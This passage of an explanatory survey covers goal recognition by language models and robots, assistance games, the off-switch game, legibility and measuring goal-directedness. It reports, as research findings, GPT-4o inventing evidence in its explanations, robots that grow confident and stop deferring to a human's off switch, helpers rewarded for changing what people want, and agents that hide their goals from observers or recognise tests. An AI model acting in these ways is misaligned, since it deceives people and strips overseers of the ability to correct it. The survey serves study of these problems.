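With a tenth of the trace, GPT-OSS included the true goal more often than the landmark method did, but only by naming almost four times as many goals. Someone who had to act on a single guess would do better with the landmark method at that point, and slightly better with GPT-OSS once the full trace was available. With the full trace, GPT-OSS took over 90 seconds per problem on the researchers' hardware, while the landmark method took a few seconds.

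The number of goals GPT-5.4 listed also explains why its accuracy fell between 10% and 30%. It cut its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and too often removed the true one. In one Blocks World problem, it correctly narrowed the candidates to four, including the true goal, but then settled on a single wrong goal.

GPT-4o also invented evidence in its explanations. For example, it claimed that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did, and in another case it justified its top score with two blocks that hadn't appeared in the observations. All the models tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first one, even though the order of the list carries no information about what the agent wants.

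### Was it a fair test?

The test may have made the models look worse than they are, because the prompt didn't tell them that the trace could have gaps. If the agent puts down a block that nobody saw it pick up, the sequence looks impossible to a model that assumes the trace is complete. GPT-OSS sometimes ignored such gaps, but in one problem it responded by scoring every goal equally. Qwen sometimes declared the sequence impossible and refused to answer.

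The models also had to write their scores before their explanations. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order to keep the explanations from influencing the scores. But the order has little effect on models that reason at length before they write any answer. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per problem. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900, and they must have used many of these to list and score the goals. GPT-OSS may have done best largely because it reasoned more, and GPT-5.4 might do far better if it could reason at similar length.

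Neither feature is a good excuse for the errors on complete traces. In Blocks World, an observer with the full trace hardly has to infer anything, because it can carry out the moves one by one and check which candidate goal describes the final stacks. GPT-5.4 still missed the true goal in 23% of these problems, and in one it got a ten-block stack entirely wrong. That looks like losing track of the blocks rather than misjudging the agent's goal.

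Stronger models have come out since this study, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### Reading intent from screens and clicks

A person using a phone or computer leaves a record of screens, taps and typing, which nobody has translated into a planning language. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) notes that a raw click is only a pair of coordinates and doesn't show intent on its own. The observer needs screenshots from before and after the click to know what the person clicked on.

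In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) set out the task of describing a user's goal in words from a record of their actions in a user interface. They took datasets built for training AI agents, in which people had carried out written instructions on websites and Android phones. They then swapped the input and output, so the observer receives the recording and has to recover the instruction.

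The answers are hard to mark because two descriptions can use different words for the same goal. Berkovitch and colleagues say that task A satisfies task B if every reasonable way of doing A also achieves B. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the other way round. This pair is only a partial match, because a full match requires each task to satisfy the other.

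| Descriptions that fully matched the instruction | Websites | Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

Both models are now old. The human results are more interesting because they show that observers can agree with each other and still be wrong if they all lack the same information. On Android, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the true instruction only 76% of the time. When the instruction was to turn on the WiFi and it was already on, the recording showed someone opening the settings and stopping. The describers inferred that the person wanted to see the WiFi settings, which was reasonable but wrong.

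Several descriptions can also fit a record equally well. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may want that restaurant, any sushi, or any meal in the area, and the difference might show only if the restaurant were full. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, give the example of a traveller who may have picked a flight for its price or its departure time. They treat the human scores of 80% and 76% as a practical upper limit for this task.

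Cohen and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that the record of the user's actions never has to leave it. In their system, one model summarises each action, using the screens just before and after it as context. A second model then infers the user's overall intent from the summaries. The system discards any guesses the first model makes about what the user wants, because they were making the final answer worse.

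Their marking scheme, BiFact, splits each description into separate facts. Suppose the true intent is to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the observer writes "book a morning flight to Los Angeles on Friday". Three of the observer's four facts are right, so precision is 75%. The observer has found all three true facts, so recall is 100%.

The second model's training examples paired incomplete summaries with complete intents, so the model initially learned to match the intents by inventing plausible details. Cohen and colleagues fixed this by removing details from the training intents that weren't in the summaries. The resulting small model scored higher than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on websites and about the same on Android.

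These datasets are tidier than real life. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that the user succeeded, which excludes the kind of failure Alanqary and colleagues studied. Each recording also covers a single task, and *FC-MIR* (2025) points out that real records contain a lot of redundant or ineffective activity.

In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 67.5 hours of novices thinking aloud as they worked on open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. The researchers used this narration to establish the right answers but gave the models only the video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, picking the novice's immediate goal from four options 71% of the time. Its accuracy dropped to 65% when the right option had to beat each wrong one in a separate comparison. Accuracy rose as the models saw more of the video.

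The models were worse at telling how the work was going, and often mistook frustration for confident progress. Yang and colleagues note that someone who is confused and someone who is carefully refining a design may both produce the same repeated clicks on undo.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) tested whether models could split a continuous stream of phone use into separate intentions and describe each one. The off-the-shelf models were all fairly old, and most found fewer than a quarter of the segments. Small models trained on the study's data found 97% to 100%. But participants had stated their intentions whenever the phone detected a switch between apps, so a model could probably find most of the boundaries by looking for those switches. Training improved the descriptions less. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, their similarity to the participants' own descriptions was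 at most 0.32 for off-the-shelf models and about 0.5 for the trained ones.

### Combining a language model with inverse planning

Another approach uses a language model only for the parts of inverse planning that are hard to write by hand. The model proposes combinations of goals and beliefs, and estimates how likely the observed actions would be if a person had each combination. Bayes' rule then turns these estimates into a posterior probability for each combination.

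In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested this on a version of the food-truck problem. A person sees at the start that a Chinese restaurant is open, but walks on to a room from which they see that the Japanese restaurant is closed. They then turn back and eat Chinese food. The obvious inference is that they wanted Japanese food most and Chinese second.

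The observer started with 20 possible explanations, each with a prior of 5%. The hybrid, which used estimates from GPT-4o, gave the right explanation a probability of 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave the right explanation 1.2%, below the prior. Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, apparently because they relied on what the person ate and ignored the detour. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the hybrid correctly gave only 0.3% to the explanation that had been right in the first case.

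Someone still has to decide which beliefs and goals to include in the calculation. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the language model do this too. In one of their examples, a monkey damages a florist's roses while she isn't looking, and she then starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM first includes only the state of the roses, what the florist saw and what she believes, and it estimates a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. It then adds her action and her goal. She wouldn't make a bouquet from roses she knew were damaged, so she must think they are fresh.

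AutoToM keeps adding variables or earlier events until its confidence is high enough, with a small penalty for each extra variable. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the method could stop at a wrong answer in which it has high confidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes leaves out a relevant variable or misjudges the likelihoods of similar explanations.

In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, including their own hybrid, PIP-ToM. One of their tests was MMToM-QA, a set of 600 two-choice questions about people looking for things in a simulated home. Half the questions are about the person's beliefs and half are about their goal.

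| Observer | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 91.0% | 85.7% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% |

GPT-5.4 almost always correctly identified what the person believed, but it did no better than chance at inferring what they wanted. GPT-4o did worse than chance, so something in the questions must have consistently misled it.

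PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done, which stops the system from attributing its own information to the characters. Liao and colleagues tested these records on stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away. The system correctly identified where the absent character thought the object was 22% of the time without the records and 99% of the time with them. Even without the records, it always identified the object's actual location.

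PIP-ToM then raises or lowers the scores in an AutoToM-style calculation, depending on whether the evidence supports each explanation. Liao and colleagues describe these adjustments as heuristic, so the final scores may not be reliable probabilities. The system also uses rules adapted to each type of question in these tests, so it might do worse on unfamiliar types.

PDDL-Mind gives the most informative result in the table. It translates the story into a planning language and checks that each action is possible and has the right effects, but it doesn't do any inverse planning. It still raised GPT-4o's score on the goal questions from 32% to 86%. Much of what looks like poor reasoning about goals may therefore be a failure to keep track of what has happened in the story.

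Other hybrids divide the work differently. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the language model only translates statements about beliefs into logic, and a planner like the one in SIPS does the inference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a building robot whose language model predicts what the human would do under each candidate goal and compares the prediction with what the human did. This way, the robot doesn't have to compute an optimal policy for every goal.

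*MindZero* (2026) trains a language model to infer goals and beliefs itself, by rewarding it for proposing ones that make the observed actions likely. This training needs no labels of what people were thinking. But when several goals explain the actions equally well, the reward can favour one only through whatever prior the designer builds in.

### Weighing evidence or recalling habits

Gusmão and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's flat accuracy as a sign that it relies on prior knowledge of the domain and doesn't use the trace. GPT-OSS can't have relied only on prior knowledge, because its accuracy rose from 67% to 97% as it was given more of the trace, while its prior knowledge stayed the same.

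It is unclear how much GPT-4o's errors came from relying on priors, since text about human habits gives an observer little reason to expect one stack of lettered blocks over another. With complete traces in the port domain, it returned an average of 1.9 goals out of about 7.3 and was right 25% of the time, which is roughly what random picking would achieve. An observer who had lost track of the containers would get the same result. Together with GPT-5.4's errors on complete traces and the success of PDDL-Mind, this suggests that failing to keep track of the state was at least as big a problem as relying on priors.

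*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) reports that language models can be good at inferring beliefs and still fail to find the best plan. An observer who can't work out what someone with a given belief and goal should do next will struggle to recognise the goal from that person's actions. This could be another reason GPT-5.4 did so well on beliefs and so badly on goals.

To test whether language models rely on recall in planning, researchers have disguised the names of objects and actions, replacing "stack", for example, with an unrelated word or a random string. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved at most one of 600 disguised Blocks World problems. Newer models depend much less on names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised familiar puzzles despite the disguise.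 In four domains that it didn't recognise, it still solved nearly all the tasks it had solved with the normal names. This makes recall a less likely explanation for the best models' success, at least in planning. Gusmão and colleagues list the same test for goal recognition as future work.

Records of everyday computer use are harder to interpret because most people's goals there are ordinary. An observer that guesses the usual reason for opening a travel site will often be right, so a high score doesn't show whether it used the clicks. A simple check is to ask the observer for the goal before showing it any of the record. If it scores almost as well as it does with the whole record, it is mostly guessing what people usually want.

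## Helpers that act on inferred goals, and agents that know they are watched

The observers described so far only watch. An observer that also helps changes the behaviour it observes. If a host sees a guest reach for the kettle and fills it first, the trace never shows the guest filling it. The guest also has more reason to act in ways that make their goal clear, because being understood now brings help.

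### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The human knows the reward function, while the robot only knows how likely each possible reward function is. They can see each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

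E[Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aᴴₜ and aᴿₜ are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The symbol θ stands for whatever only the human knows, such as a preference for tea.

In an assistance game, a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee aims for that person to have coffee. If it instead adopted the person's reward function as its own, it would want coffee for itself. Assistance games also drop the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning that people act as though nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

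The rules don't require the human to teach, but teaching often leads to a better result. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that saw this and assumed the person was working alone would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

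### When to act, ask or wait

Suppose a kitchen robot thinks there is a 60% chance that someone wants tea and a 40% chance that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one −6. The robot has three options:

- It can make tea at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6.
- It can ask. The person always answers correctly, but the interruption costs 2, so asking is worth 8.
- It can wait to see whether the person reaches for the tea tin or the coffee jar, then make the more likely drink. People reach for the right container 90% of the time, and the delay costs 1, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 7.4.

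The best option changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Act at once | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure of tea | 3.6 | **8** | 7.4 |
| 60% sure, but the person is on the phone, so a question costs 3 | 3.6 | 7 | **7.4** |
| 95% sure of tea | **9.2** | 8 | 8.2 |

When the robot is 95% sure the person wants tea, waiting only delays the drink. Even if the person reached for the coffee jar, tea would still be 68% likely, so the robot would make tea whatever it saw. But if a wrong drink carried a penalty of 50 instead of 6, acting at once would be worth only 7, and the robot should ask even though it is 95% sure.

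*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) gives a stopping rule of this kind, in which a robot asks a question only if its expected value outweighs the burden of asking it. The robot also accounts for how easily the person can answer, because hard questions lead to wrong answers and indecision.

### Letting the person say no

A helper can also announce its next action and give the person a chance to stop it. The same four researchers analysed this option in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act, propose the action and wait for a response, or switch itself off. If U is the action's value to the person and switching off is worth 0, a person who always decides correctly will allow the action only when U is positive. Proposing then has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than that of acting or switching off.

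With the kitchen robot's original numbers, proposing tea is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 3.6 for just making it. The robot gains because the person stops it whenever tea would be a mistake. A robot that was certain tea was right would gain nothing by proposing it, since it would expect the person to agree.

But people make mistakes, so the robot should ask only if it is uncertain enough for their judgement to help. If the person makes the wrong decision more than about 29% of the time, the robot that is 60% sure does better by going ahead without asking. For the robot that is 95% sure, the limit is about 3%. As an example of when it is sensible to ignore the person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

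The same reasoning is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers robots with errors in their model of the possible reward functions. If the true reward function isn't one of the possibilities (the missing-goal problem again), the robot can become certain of a false one, stop deferring to the human and act on its mistake.

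### Do assistants ask, and does it help?

Language-model assistants often ask too few clarifying questions. According to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), they tend to answer directly and fill gaps in a request with assumptions. This may be partly because developers commonly train them to produce single responses that people rate highly, which gives them little incentive to ask a question that would lead to a better answer later.

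*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that participants whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and made fewer follow-up requests about their preferences. But the questions also changed how people engaged with the answer and how much they relied on it. The study recommends checking whether people still inspect and question an assistant's answers after it has asked what they want. A person who feels understood may check less carefully, and satisfaction ratings wouldn't show this.

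The choice of question also matters. People teaching a robot by demonstration can't attend to everything, so they convey some aspects of the task badly. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot uses the demonstrations to identify those aspects, then asks the person to choose between options that differ in them. It also explains what to pay attention to. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot recover what people valued, and they worked better together. In simulations with few questions, targeting the questions improved on a standard method by up to 30.8%.

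### Reading actions as signals

People can also convey information through their actions without being asked. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can be impossible to correct if it doesn't allow for this.

In their example, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The human wants either a "wide" shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The human must put their block at the side if they want the wide shape, but can start with either block if they want the tall one, so a robot that ignores signalling assumes that someone who wants the tall shape chooses at random.

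Suppose this robot begins with a 25% belief in the wide shape. If the human puts a block at the side, the belief rises only to

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

If the human starts by putting a block at the side, the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If the human starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way the robot builds the tall shape, and the human can't stop it. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape. Having the robot assume that the human is more rational doesn't help, because starting at the side is perfectly rational for both goals.

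A robot that expects the human to signal their goal reasons one step further. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The human loses no efficiency by signalling, since both moves were efficient. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal strategy when each goal has its own signal that the human can give without losing efficiency. They tested the method only in simulation.

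It can go wrong if the person isn't signalling. The table gives the chance of building the right shape in this example, when the wide shape is the true goal 25% of the time.

| | Person signals | Person doesn't signal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects signals | 100% | 62.5% |
| Robot doesn't expect signals | 75% | 75% |

The robot that expects signals fails when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game where both players share a reward, wrongly expecting signals is never better than missing real ones.

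They also used data from 60 people who walked across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half were only trying to score well, and the other half knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over the same safe tiles. Even from the teachers' routes, a robot that expected teaching inferred the tile values no better than one that didn't. Milli and Dragan suggest this is because people vary in how much they teach, but having the robot estimate how much each person taught didn't help.

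Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives the person more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good reason to prefer such a robot when people know how it works and can learn its conventions. A robot working with strangers should probably rely less on signals, or ask.

### Combining actions with instructions

Instructions are a more explicit signal, but people leave a lot out of them. Someone who puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" expects the helper to work out how many to bring. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces a helper called CLIPS that combines instructions with inverse planning.

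CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, follows their own part of it and sometimes describes a few of its important steps. For each possible goal g and joint plan π, the helper calculates

P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) · Π P(aᴴₜ | sₜ, π) · P(uₜ | sₜ, π)

where aᴴₜ is the person's action and uₜ is what they say, if anything. (The full formula also includes the chance that the world changes as it did.) The action probabilities come from a Boltzmann policy. A language model estimates how likely the words would be as a description of the plan. The helper then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still plausible.

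The formula leaves out the probability of the helper's own actions because those actions aren't evidence about the person. If it were included, a helper that has stood still since the start could conclude from its own inaction that the person must want something that needs no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of the gem maze, with four gems, and 25 in a simulated home. They also asked 100 people to judge problems from the maze, with 50 people judging each one. These are the maze results:

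| Observer | Probability of the true goal | Best ways to help that it found | Cost to the person, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 85% | – |
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 55% | 83% | 1.18 |
| Actions only | 31% | 40% | 1.46 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 37% | – |

Guessing at random among four possible gems would give the true one a probability of 25%, so the actions alone revealed very little. They became useful when combined with an instruction. If someone asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, their route can show which one they need. CLIPS's inferences about goals had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgements. In the simulated home, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 63% when it used both words and actions, compared with 37% from words alone and 25% from actions alone.

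CLIPS could also help without settling on one goal. In one problem, the person asked it to unlock a red door, and there were two. It chose the one that led to both gems the person might want.

The researchers wrote the problems to vary how much the actions and words revealed, so the results don't show how often people's real instructions need this kind of interpretation. The person being helped was simulated, and the 100 people only watched and gave judgements. CLIPS also considers every possible goal in turn, which would take too long if there were many, and it can't ask questions.

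### Building houses with an assistant

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a much larger assistance game and tested the resulting assistant with people it was helping. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward and each mistake subtracts 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant can't consider them one by one.

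A standard reinforcement learning method did badly. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict what belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to search through possible futures, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person, and the choice of simulation greatly affected how helpful the assistant became. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward built faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Assistants trained with them were the least helpful when paired with other simulated people. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined imitation with planning. This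 is direct evidence that training with a poor model of a person makes an assistant less helpful, even when the person knows exactly what the goal is.

In the main study, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and participants didn't know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

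Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

The comparison with imitation was somewhat uneven because the recordings contained only nine sessions of an expert helping. The imitation-trained assistant had, however, first learned to predict building from 10,000 simulated sessions. More examples of good help might have narrowed the gap. Minecraft also makes success easy to define, since every block is either right or wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language-model assistants the same way, with a second language model judging whether the user got what they wanted, but they haven't tested this.

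### When help changes what the person wants

A helper's model of the person will always be somewhat wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* finds that many plausible errors in such a model, including mild ones, can seriously distort the inferred rewards. Interaction helps with some of these errors because the person can correct the helper, as the Minecraft players did, but only if the person notices the mistake and the helper treats the correction as evidence.

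Correction is less useful when the help has changed what the person wants. The assistance game assumes that θ stays fixed. Suppose a kitchen robot makes excellent coffee and poor tea, and learns from how satisfied the person is. If it can persuade a tea drinker to prefer coffee, the person will be happier with their drinks and the robot will get a higher score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward this kind of influence, even when the person wouldn't have wanted it.

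If the robot judges outcomes by what the person wanted at the start, it will resist changes they would welcome, such as acquiring a taste for something new. If it judges by what they want at the end, it has a reason to manipulate them. The paper compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change, and all of them either risk unwanted influence or make the AI system too cautious.

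### Making a goal easy to see

People also have to infer what robots are doing. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused qualities of movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement.

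The most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. Legibility is the average probability that an observer gives to the true goal G during the movement, with earlier moments counting for more:

legibility = Σ P(G | path up to t) · (T − t) / Σ (T − t)

Here T is the time when the movement ends. The original version uses an integral because movement is continuous. The probability comes from the extra cost of the path so far, as in the three-goal grid.

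Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart. A robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of them, midway between the two, and reaches for the cup on the right. It can go straight there, a path of 41.2 cm, or first head further to the right and then turn in towards the cup, a path of 45.6 cm. The table gives the probability at three points that the right-hand cup is the goal, assuming a penalty of 0.2 for each extra centimetre.

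| Distance forward | Weight | Straight path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 20 cm | 2 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 30 cm | 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| **Legibility** | | **0.67** | **0.82** |

The straight path is more efficient, but it passes closer to the route to the other cup, so it leaves the observer in doubt for longer. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that predictability and legibility can conflict in this way.

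In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested robot paths with novice users. Moderate exaggeration made the robot's goal significantly easier to recognise, but too much made the movement confusing, and people were much less confident that they knew the goal. The formula doesn't predict this because it includes only the two cups as possible goals. A hand that swings far out to the right still fits the right-hand cup better than the left, but a person watching may start to suspect that it isn't reaching for either. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path can stray from what an observer would expect.

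### Designing the space

Sometimes it is easier to change the environment than the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) ask how to modify an environment so that anyone moving through it reveals their goal as early as possible. They measure this by worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest distance an agent can travel along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear, so a lower value is better for the observer.

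In the earlier five-by-five grid, with only A at (4,0) and B at (4,4) as possible goals, an agent can walk four steps east along the bottom row, all the way to A's cell, while still on a shortest route to B. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 4. If a barrier blocks upward moves from the bottom row in columns 1 to 4, the agent can move up from that row only at the start. An efficient agent must then step north first to reach B and east first to reach A, so the first step reveals the goal and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. The shortest routes are still 4 steps to A and 8 to B.

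However, the barrier does affect people who change their minds. Someone who has reached A and then decides to go to B has to walk 12 steps instead of 4. The measure doesn't count the extra steps because it includes only routes from the start.

*Goal Recognition Design – Survey* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2020) gives a similar example in an airport, where passengers walk through a room towards either domestic or international gates. Putting a fountain near the entrance reduces the measure from 4 to 0 without making either route longer. Moving the furniture in a home for someone with a disability might similarly let a monitoring system recognise sooner that the person is heading for a hot oven.

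These guarantees depend on the agent behaving optimally and its actions having predictable results. If people sometimes end up in a neighbouring cell by accident, one step east no longer proves that they are going to A. Later versions of the method use expected costs for such cases, and can weight goals by how likely they are. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren and colleagues, 2015) allows for limited detours, whether careless or deliberate.

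### Agents that take the observer into account

An adversarial agent that knows how the observer draws conclusions can keep its goal ambiguous, perhaps to protect its privacy or hide a planned attack.

Such behaviour undermines the methods that compare costs. In the three-goal grid, one step north made the observer 87% sure of B. If an agent going to A might take that step to influence the observer, 87% is too high, and the observer can't calculate the error from the costs alone. The same problem affects tests of AI models that can tell they are being tested.

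*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) argues that shortest paths and worst-case distinctiveness are no longer suitable for agents of this kind. It models the situation as a game in which an attacker weighs the length of a route against the risk of early discovery, and a defender who doesn't know the target decides what to protect. The defender looks for a strategy that works well against the attacker's best response, without assuming that the attacker is unaware of being watched. But the defender must know the possible targets and how much the attacker cares about delay and discovery, and an observer may know neither.

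## Testing whether an AI agent is pursuing a goal

The methods described so far mostly assume that the observed agent has a goal, so they would assign one even to a leaf blowing across a yard. This assumption is safe for a person making tea, but less safe for a language model that books flights or edits code, because the model may be pursuing the goal in its instructions, pursuing a different one, or just continuing a familiar pattern of steps.

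### What counts as having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals "taking the intentional stance". He argues that an observer is justified in taking this stance when it helps to predict what the system will do. For example, hardly anyone could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code, but a good player can predict many of them by assuming that the program is trying to win. Saying that an electric kettle wants its water to boil has no such advantage, because a description of the heating element and the switch predicts the kettle's behaviour just as well.

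On a rival view, a goal is a state inside the agent that causes its actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) connects this view with efforts to find goals in a neural network's internal activity. Researchers who accept Dennett's answer can test for a goal by watching behaviour, but on the rival view they also have to find the goal inside the system.

### Comparing a goal with chance

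MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better a proposed goal predicts an agent's decisions than random guessing does. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For one decision with n options, the formula is

goal-directedness = max over β of E[ln P(a | s, β) − ln(1/n)]

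P is the probability that a Boltzmann policy gives to action a in situation s, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. The observer tries every value of β, including negative ones, and keeps the one that predicts best, so an agent that often makes mistakes can still get a positive score. If there are several decisions, the observer adds up their terms. The name comes from the Boltzmann policy being the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, so using it requires the fewest extra assumptions.

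In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is about 0.69, which makes the Boltzmann policy go towards the cheese 80% of the time too. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

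| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |

The score can be read as the strength of the evidence. Over 20 choices, a mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time would typically score about 3.9, or odds of nearly 50 to 1 that it is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β then halves.

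If the observer doesn't know what the goal might be, a program can search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. Both scores fell as the agent moved at random more often. The researchers then made the target area larger. The score for the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving now led to success, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The search still gave a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, and the narrower goal "reach those particular squares" predicted this better than the goal it had been given.

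### Where this measure fails

In the last row of the table, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time oddly scores the same as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance would fix this.

Choosing the outcomes is a harder problem. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly that, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. The observer has to choose outcomes beyond the agent's own actions, and if they leave out the one the agent is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low.

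The score also applies only to the situations where the observer measured it. The CoinRun agent would have scored highly for "get the coin" during training, but not after the researchers moved the coin. Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may also be impractical for complicated environments.

Finally, a low score can mean that the agent lacks skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go the wrong way half the time however much it wants the cheese.

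### Not trying or not able

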